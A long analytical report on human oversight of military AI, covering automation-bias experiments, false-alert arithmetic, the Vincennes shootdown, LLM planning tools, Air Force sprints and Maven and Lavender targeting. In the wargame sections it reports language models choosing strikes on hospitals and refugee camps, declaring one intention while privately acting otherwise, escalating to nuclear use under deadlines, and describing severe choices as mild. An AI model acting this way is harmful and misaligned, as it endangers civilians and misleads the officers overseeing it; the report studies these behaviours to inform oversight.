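The 702 young people came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger experiment, which gave the same test to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it better. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

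With other characteristics held constant, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. As expected, the rate rose with more background, to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

These percentages measure how often people switched, not how often they were wrong. Half the advice was correct, so switching could make an answer right as easily as wrong. Some evidence suggests that knowledge improved judgement. Among people who had done badly when practising, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. The curve is less certain at the high end of the index because few people scored there. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

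If the curve also holds for soldiers, a short course could make them trust a system more without making them much better at finding its mistakes. Instructors could test this in the US Army's planned eight-hour course for Maven operators by including wrong detections in the exercises and comparing how many the students catch at the start and end of the course.

Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for people who got every round right. This makes sense, since people who are good at a task need less help. But when the adviser was a human analyst with extensive testing and training, people switched about 24 per cent of the time however well they had done in practice. Replacing a machine's advice with a trusted colleague's therefore doesn't necessarily make people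 check more carefully.

### Serving officers, explanations and time pressure

There is much less evidence on how serving officers check software. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, one with Robert Sparrow, in which some military groups trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how armies should use and oversee it. These surveys measure beliefs, and an officer who supports strict oversight in a questionnaire may still approve the fortieth request of a night shift without opening the video. Kahn and colleagues want researchers to run similar experiments with sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers.

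Engineers often propose that software should explain its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, argue that the best designs make people think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, the screen might list the truck's mast, chassis and wheels as matches for a launcher, but a drilling rig has all three. A more useful screen might hide the label until the analyst had written down what she saw. This would follow the order of events in the West Point experiment, but it would use up some of the time that the software saves.

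The experimental evidence on time pressure is limited. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds gave people less time and also showed them less of the aircraft, so the result can't separate the effects of haste and poor visibility. Both leave a person with less evidence of her own, which makes it more reasonable to accept advice and harder to find a mistake in it. The study also did not test the effect of workload. Participants looked at one aircraft at a time and had nothing else to do, while an officer may have to follow several tracks, answer the radio and prepare a briefing.

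### Why most alerts can be false

Even an attentive reviewer faces a difficulty when real targets are rare, because most of the software's flags can be wrong. Suppose a day's images contain 10,000 objects, of which 200 are real targets. The software flags 95 per cent of the real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95 per cent of everything else (its specificity). It therefore flags 190 real targets and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 other objects, which is 490. Only 190 of its 680 flags, or 28 per cent, are right.

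An officer who hears that the system is "95 per cent accurate" may wrongly assume that 95 of every 100 flags are real targets. The true share is much lower because other objects outnumber targets by 49 to one, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The share also varies by place. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects were real targets, as might happen in a desert full of tanks, the same software would flag 1,900 of them and 400 other objects, so 83 per cent of its flags would be right. A soldier who learned to trust the software there would trust it far too much in a town.

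Now a reviewer examines the 680 flags. She rejects 80 per cent of the false ones, leaving 98, and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones, which is about 180. Real targets now make up 65 per cent of the list, which is a large improvement, though about one in three of the remaining flags is still a mistake.

How much her review improves the list depends on the rate at which she keeps true flags divided by the rate at which she keeps false ones. She keeps 95 per cent of the true flags and 20 per cent of the false ones, a ratio of 4.75. Before the review there are 190 true flags and 490 false ones, or odds of 0.39 to one. Her review multiplies those odds by 4.75, to about 1.84 to one, so about 65 per cent of the flags she keeps are true. If she kept true and false flags at equal rates, the ratio would be one, and her review could shorten the list but not raise the share of true flags.

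The gain shrinks when she has only the data the program used. The 490 false flags are the objects that looked most like targets in that data. If she has the same blurred image of a long vehicle with a folded mast, it will probably look like a launcher to her too. She will still catch some mistakes, because people and programs process images differently, and she may recognise a shadow or a row of greenhouses at once. But if she rejects only 20 per cent of the false flags, 392 remain alongside about 180 true ones. The share of real targets is then about 32 per cent, hardly better than before she started.

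| List | Real targets | Other objects | Share that are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the images | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| The software's flags | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| After a reviewer with independent evidence | About 180 | 98 | 65% |
| After a reviewer with only the machine's image | About 180 | 392 | 32% |

Independent evidence might be a second drone pass from a lower angle, a radar track that leads to the truck, or a call to the local water authority. More reviewers can also help, but only if their judgements are independent. A second person who performed as well as the first and made unrelated mistakes would raise the share from 65 to about 90 per cent. If the second person only read the first one's note and looked at the same image, the file would show two human confirmations but the share would hardly change.

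The share of accepted flags that are correct is also, by itself, a poor measure of a reviewer. A reviewer with a strong aversion to the software might reject 95 per cent of the false flags but also half the true ones. About 80 per cent of the flags she kept would be real targets, so she would appear more reliable than her colleague. But she and the software would together have missed 105 of the 200 targets, some of which might be launchers aimed at a town. Those 105 include ten that the software never flagged, which no reviewer of its flags could recover.

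### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews of older air-defence systems have faced similar decisions with much less time. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, one of two such accidents that year, which together killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification friend or foe equipment, which is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an automated aid made an error and people then failed to stop it.

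The units' established practice also favoured the automatic settings. Crew members who accepted the system's classification were therefore doing what the organisation expected, and teaching them about automation bias would have addressed only part of the problem. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue, more generally, that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures.

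### What Aegis showed on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

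The official inquiry contradicts that account. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis's accurate measurements showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting an ordinary identification code, Mode III 6760. This fitted an airliner, but Crowe pointed out that an attacker could use the same mode as a disguise.

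The crew supplied the identification. They were under regional orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An operator then noticed a brief signal that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still set to the area around the airport after the airliner had left. He announced an F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large display. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that entering the aircraft in the system as an F-14 created a "positive, authoritative identification". After that, anyone who checked the screen saw a colleague's guess. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else challenged the label.

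In the last minute or so before the captain fired, a petty officer tracking aircraft reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings show it climbing through 12,000 feet. Small read-outs at the consoles showed the correct altitude, but the large screens could not show altitude in real time. The captain's adviser on air defence did not check the read-out directly in front of him. He told the inquiry that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him. Three others in the room believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

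Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested that stress and expectation had distorted what the crew perceived. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and people already certain that a fighter is approaching may reject readings that don't fit. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, explores a more mechanical explanation, that the crew confused the computer's track numbers for two aircraft.

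The inquiry's timeline shows how the crew could have read the wrong aircraft's data. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner, Flight 655, as number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported it as 4131, and the system adopted that number. A few minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a military aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered Flight 655 flying at about 450 knots, although the ship's radar had recorded about 380. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that they had looked at the wrong aircraft. If they did, they were checking the machine's data and were misled because it had reused a number.

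The crew had just over seven minutes between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, and Crist put the captain's own time to decide at less than one minute. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. A sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks, and so many people were using the internal voice channel that it was hard to pass on information. The officer who had to authorise the missiles repeatedly pressed the wrong button. The captain of the Sides judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, partly because it wasn't heading for his ship.

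Aegis made no recommendation for the crew to follow or reject, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes the case well. Crew members relied on one another's reports and left accurate data unread, much as participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment deferred to a well-trained human analyst regardless of their own skill. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching, had left an airfield that the military also used, and had not answered the ship's warnings.

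The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and that nobody would be disciplined. Crowe wanted engineers to look for ways to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The captain would then have seen the correct information beside the "F-14" label that his own crew had entered.

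## Language models that draft plans for commanders

The captain of the Vincennes had one decision to make and knew what it was. A commander planning an operation usually has more time, but someone must first work out what the choices are. Staffs do this by drafting and comparing several candidate plans, called courses of action. Language models, which learn to write from large collections of text, can now produce such drafts in seconds.

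### From the commander's aim to a ranked list

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a design in which software begins by reading the order from higher headquarters. For the brigade commander who wants to hold a river crossing until the weekend, it would extract the tasks in that order and the intent of the commanders one and two levels above her. She would add inferred tasks, which the order doesn't mention but which she thinks the mission requires. This analysis of the mission needs more precision than any other stage, according to the paper, because mistakes in it lead to flawed plans.

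The model then receives the aim and the situation and writes several plans. COA-GPT, a research system from 2024, accepted this information as text or images and returned plans within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). Its developers supplied military doctrine with each request instead of retraining the model.

A well-written plan may still be impossible to carry out, for example because it sends tanks over a footbridge. *IFPV* (2026) therefore pairs a planner with a separate stage that verifies its plans, and the planner has to respect limits of space, resources and coordination. Many simulators follow hand-written rules, which make their results repeatable and easy to explain, but they cope poorly with tactics the rules don't cover. If no rule covers barges, the simulated enemy will never cross a river on them,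 and plans will look safer than they are.

A scoring rule then ranks the plans. Suppose the simulator predicts that with an ambush on the far bank, the brigade would destroy 40 enemy vehicles, lose 25 of its own and have a 60 per cent chance of holding the crossing. With a defence behind the river, it would destroy 15, lose 10 and have an 85 per cent chance. If the rule subtracts the brigade's losses from the enemy's, the ambush scores 15 and the defence 5, although the defence is much more likely to achieve the commander's aim. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns against such scoring because software that optimises only for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the old mistakes of attrition warfare.

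Finally, the staff examine the leading plans, change them where necessary and present them to the commander. The Pentagon ordered a prototype of such a system, Thunderforge, in March 2025. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), it should draft plans and orders and test courses of action in automated wargames, with human oversight built in.

### Options that never reach the commander

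A commander who sees all the plans can overrule a bad ranking, but she is less likely to notice that a plan is missing. Suppose the software interprets "hold the crossing" as an instruction to keep the bridge intact. None of its plans will then involve blowing up the bridge, though that might stop the enemy for several days with few losses. The commander studies three plans for an hour, rejects two and improves the third. She is in the loop by any definition and under no time pressure, but an assumption she never saw has removed what may have been her best option.

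A human chief of staff may also drop a plan, perhaps because he thinks the general will dislike it. But several officers will usually know he dropped it, and one of them may object.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's work on battle-management software, compares the software to a good staff officer who packages options for a general. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that Ohlund wants it to present "the highest quality menu of decisions". The comparison is fair, but a staff that chooses which options to present also decides what to leave out, as the filter room did in the Battle of Britain.

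*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) extends Annett and Giordano's case against relying on final approval. Annett adds "human-near-the-loop" to the usual labels, meaning continuous influence over how a problem is framed, which thresholds apply and what the commander intends. At the river crossing, this could mean showing the commander the software's assumptions before it starts planning, so that she could delete "keep the bridge intact" in a few seconds. If she saw only the finished plans, she would have to infer that assumption from what the plans had in common.

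### The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints

The most detailed public figures on planning software come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), two-week events in Las Vegas where programmers build tools alongside air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight. Some caution is warranted because the figures come from releases written by Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs. Only her release on the third sprint mentions language models, so the results are evidence about planning software in general.

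| Event | Teams building tools | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | 5 | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 7 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with people's; 70% valid in one case |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 7 | Draft whole courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | 97% viable for the best tools, against 48% for people |
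| MASH, May 2026 | 7 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, according to one officer | No error rate |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not given | Ambiguous problems for a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew | No figure | No figure |

In the first sprint, crews ran one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). With the software, they also produced three times as many valid solutions. Because every crew used the software second, practice may explain part of the improvement, though probably not a sevenfold one. The organisers could have checked this by having half the crews start with the software.

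The second sprint shows why the ranking of options matters. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. An officer with the same hour would have three minutes per problem, or 0.6 seconds per option, so she would have to rely on the software to choose the few she read. Both tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. If 70 per cent of the options were valid, as with one algorithm Henley mentions, 90 of every 300 would be faulty. Henley adds that a single change to that algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 per cent.

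Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more cautious than the release. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Some, for example, chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. He blamed such mistakes partly on the short preparation time and expected later versions to take factors like cloud into account, but he wanted a person to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

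His figures also differ from his colleagues'. He recalled that the machine took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which makes the machine about 120 times faster, and that it produced ten options to their three. Collins cites an Air Force estimate of 16 times faster, and Henley gives a figure of 30 times more options. The officials were probably counting different things, so these ratios are of little use without a definition of what was counted.

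In the third sprint, which included operators from the United States, Canada and Britain, the best tools' plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, while people typically managed 48 per cent, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares the best tools with typical people, and Henley doesn't report how many plans the judges assessed or whether they knew which ones came from software. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. The result therefore doesn't show that the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one with the infrared weapon. The organisers reported no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used the tools, called some of their plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

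In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool in a chain. The first identified possible actions, the second matched weapons to them, and the third built a plan around each match. Such a chain is less reliable than any of its parts. If each tool were right nine times in ten and their mistakes were independent, only about 73 per cent of the plans would be free of error. The service has not published the real figure. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing but that early trends again showed much faster decisions. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes harder scenarios in July, with rules of engagement that changed during the exercise and problems with no perfect answer. These scenarios are a better test of judgement, but she gives no results for speed or errors.

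None of the releases includes data on how often officers approved a faulty plan. The 97 per cent figure describes the software's output before anyone checked it. The Air Force's human-performance researchers collected data on workload and teamwork, so they may know more than the service has published. A viable plan can still lose, and the releases also don't show whether these plans would have beaten an opponent who adapted to them.

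### The Red Lines benchmark

Drinkall, of the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how language models choose targets when nobody reviews their choices. He simulated an air war among six anonymous countries, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and air strikes. Between turns, he used another prompt to summarise what had happened. He ran 90 simulations, ten for each combination of three models and three settings (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East).

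The list contained five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. A strike on a dual-use target may be lawful, but staff would have to assess each case. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks of the same kind. These estimates range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

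| Model | Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | The same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

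All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations, and their strikes became more harmful as the war went on. The model mattered more than the region. Llama 3.1 was clearly more likely than either of the others to attack a civilian target at least once, but the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

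Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions. If they had picked at random from the list, about 42 would have been strikes on civilian targets. Even Llama 3.1 averaged fewer than four, so the models avoided such targets most of the time, but even one of those strikes could hit a hospital.

The benchmark's design may have raised the numbers. Half the actions on the list were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this could have encouraged aggression. There is also no human baseline, so the results can't show whether officers given the same list would have bombed fewer power stations than the models did.

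### Models compared with human players

Early studies, which tested models now several generations old, suggested that language models were more warlike than people. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

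*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), a newer and less clear-cut comparison, used four exercises that groups of students at American universities had already played. Three were about international tensions over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group played a government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, each from a list of three to six. The researchers gave six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and lists.

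In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. That is little better than chance, since someone choosing at random from three to six options would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Solopova and colleagues measured only how similar the choices were, and the students were not experienced officers, so the low agreement doesn't show that the models chose badly.

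Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was largest for Gemini and Claude and moderate for the students. Yet all the models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A staff officer who read only the explanation attached to a plan might therefore think the plan milder than it was.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with no human players. Each turn, a model publicly declared its intention and privately chose an action, and the two could differ. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

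For anyone testing a planning assistant, the most important result of these games is the effect of deadlines. In games with no stated time limit, GPT-5.2 won none of its matches against the other two models and could seem passive. When the scenario set a deadline, it won 75 per cent and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with a deadline, dropping from winning every match to winning a third. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without deadlines could have approved it as a cautious adviser and then used it in a crisis with an ultimatum.

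### From a wargame to a headquarters

A model in these games plays a national leader whose choices take effect at once. In a headquarters, it would draft plans for a staff that includes lawyers, intelligence officers and people who know the no-strike list. That staff would almost certainly reject a plan that openly proposed bombing a refugee camp. The most shocking result in Drinkall's study is therefore the one ordinary staff procedure would be most likely to correct.

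Strikes on dual-use targets are a more realistic worry. The models chose about 15 to 17 per simulation, and a railway station in a draft plan wouldn't alarm anyone the way a refugee camp would. Staff would have to find out, under time pressure, who was using each station, port or power plant. The rise in harm over time could also matter if a headquarters kept one session running throughout an operation. Many benchmarks test models only on single questions, which would miss that rise.

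The prompts also make it hard to draw conclusions. A headquarters would presumably tell its model to follow the rules of engagement and wouldn't give it a list of options that includes attacks on hospitals. It might also use a version retrained for military work. Drinkall thinks the tendencies he found could plausibly survive such retraining, but he didn't test this.

Developers have since replaced all three models Drinkall tested. This weakens his specific numbers more than the general concern, because the 2026 studies still found escalation in newer models. But those studies didn't count unlawful strikes, so they can't show whether newer models would attack fewer civilian targets. Other researchers could find out by rerunning Drinkall's simulation, which he designed for reuse, with current models. They could also add a human review step and a group of officers working from the same list,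 which would answer two of the main objections.

### Can a model widen a staff's thinking?

Supporters of planning software argue that it can give commanders more choice. Ohlund's example is a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, reconnaissance and protection from air defences. A tired staff may work out two of these routes properly, while software can work out dozens and keep the spares ready in case the situation changes. Even a poor plan may help if it makes an officer think of something she had overlooked.

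The number of plans is weak evidence of variety. Three hundred plans could all send the same bomber along the same valley, with take-off times a minute apart, while three plans from a human staff could involve a bomber, a cyberattack and a decision to wait. Shared software could also reduce variety across an army while increasing it within each headquarters. Suppose ten unaided staffs write three plans each, with a total of 12 different ideas. If they all used the same model, each staff might get ten plans, but all ten staffs might get the same eight ideas. An enemy with a similar model could then guess many of those ideas.

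Using several models might help, since the six models in the study by Solopova and colleagues often chose differently from one another. Their agreement scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

A fair test would give the same problem to many staffs and a model to a randomly chosen half of them. Officers who didn't know which group wrote each plan would discard the unworkable ones and count the different ideas among the rest. Opposing teams would then fight against the plans the commanders chose. If the assisted staffs considered more kinds of plan and did better in those fights, the supporters would have good evidence. The researchers should also record the ideas that only the unaided staffs produced, since these would show what the model had led the others to miss. A third group could write its own plans before seeing the model's, to test whether that order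 preserves such ideas.

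## What use in war has shown about human oversight

An army that brings AI into its targeting often changes its rules, commanders and pace in the same months, so a rise in civilian deaths can have several causes. The fullest public evidence on how people supervise such software comes from American strikes in Somalia and Syria, the war in Gaza, and the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

### Somalia before and after Maven

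In December 2017, Project Maven's software reached an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. By then, American forces had spent more than a decade attacking the Islamist insurgent group al-Shabaab with raids and drones. Maven's developers had first trained their models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes these details from Katrina Manson's history of the project. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

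Almost no public evidence shows what officers did with Maven's detections. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven supported and has not said how long anyone spent checking what the software found.

Shabibi's investigation, which The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars published on 18 November 2026, therefore looks at results, comparing the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts, and dividing them gives the deaths per strike and the last column.

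| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll, and this part of the finding is less secure. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

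### Looser rules, more strikes and uncertain counts

The best rival explanation is that the United States had relaxed its rules for strikes. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who headed American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing a target had "changed dramatically". Oladipo (2026) explains in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the administration also let lower levels of command authorise strikes.

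The timing supports this explanation. According to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), American air strikes were infrequent until March 2017 and increased sharply after the directive. The conflict monitor ACLED dates the escalation from July 2017. Maven can't have started the rise because it arrived after both dates.

The looser rules also make the comparison less clear, because the "before" period runs to December 2017 and its last nine months fall under them. A better test would compare those nine months with the same months of 2018, when the rules were equally loose but Maven was in use. Even then, Maven would not be the only difference, because Bot Mutiny lists a growing use of private contractors among the changes of the period.

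The number of strikes is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because Maven may have contributed to it. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. If a drone crew used to find one truck a week that the rules allowed it to attack, and finds three with the software, strikes can triple without any change in the rules or in the software's accuracy. Adjusting the figures for the number of strikes would then remove part of Maven's effect. But commanders with looser rules and more drones would probably have struck more often even without Maven, and no public information shows how much of the increase came from each.

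Civilian casualty counts depend on who makes them. In 2018 US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and judged two of them credible, according to The Intercept (2019). That report also raises the possibility that the command classified all the military-age men it killed as combatants. Airwars' figures, by contrast, may be too high because they include alleged strikes that the US military has not necessarily confirmed. More press attention to a growing air campaign could also reveal more deaths.

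Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this and are hard to reconcile with claims that better detection has already spared civilians. They don't establish that Maven increased the harm, and the investigation doesn't claim that they do. It acknowledges other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases. The looser rules could also have masked a real improvement in accuracy. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about the findings, a spokesperson answered that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, includes no figures.

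According to Manson's history, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. It isn't clear whether they did that badly in Somalia, which wasn't new terrain for them because they had been trained on Somali footage.

### A vehicle at Barisha

In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, most of their surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

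The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, which the Pentagon opened after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR.

If this account is right, the software correctly reported a vehicle, and the mistake was the commander's decision that the people in it were a threat. But without the detection he might never have known about the vehicle, and the three men might have driven home. The software can therefore contribute to a wrongful death without making an error, by giving people more decisions to make during a raid, when they have little time to make them.

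Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, lists the evidence as press reporting only. It is still unclear what the commander saw on his screen, whether anyone told him that the detection came from software, and what other signs of danger he had.

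### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Peter Layton repeats the claim that Israeli officers reviewed each target for about 20 seconds. It comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The officers described Lavender as a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

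Gospel, which Abraham had described in November 2023, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said earlier that such software produced 100 targets a day in the fighting of May 2021, whereas people used to produce 50 a year in Gaza.

In the best-known testimony about human review, an officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and handled dozens a day. He described himself as little more than a stamp of approval. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had few or no women in such roles. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

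The officer making this check would notice if Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but would catch no other kind of error. A male police officer or civil defence worker, or a man with the same name as a militant, would pass as easily as a real militant, so such a review removes very few of the false flags.

According to Abraham's sources, the military permitted this after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real connection, or only a loose one, to an armed group. Nobody has published the sample or the staff's definition of "correct".

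The sources also said that the military often attacked such men at home, where their families were. Airwars has documented more than 5,000 civilian deaths in Gaza in October 2023. Its count doesn't show which strikes began with Lavender, Gospel or an ordinary intelligence report, so there is no figure for the harm that followed from either system.

### Israel's denial and the thresholds that commanders chose

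The Israel Defense Forces rejected Abraham's account. In a statement, they said they don't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. They called the system Abraham described a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. They also said that analysts have to examine each target independently and that officers have to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

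Both accounts can describe the same database, one that combines many sources and scores the people in it. The real disagreement is about how it was used. The military described what its procedures require, while the officers described what they said they did in the first weeks of a war. Both could be accurate, since an army can require analysts to verify every name without every shift following the rule. Records of how long each analyst kept each file open could settle the matter, but Israel has not published any.

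Later reporting focused more on commanders' instructions than on the software. In December 2024 *The New York Times* described an order that the Israeli military issued on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but said its forces had acted lawfully.

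Abraham's sources also said that the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths when targeting a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. They added that the length of Lavender's list depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a member of Hamas.

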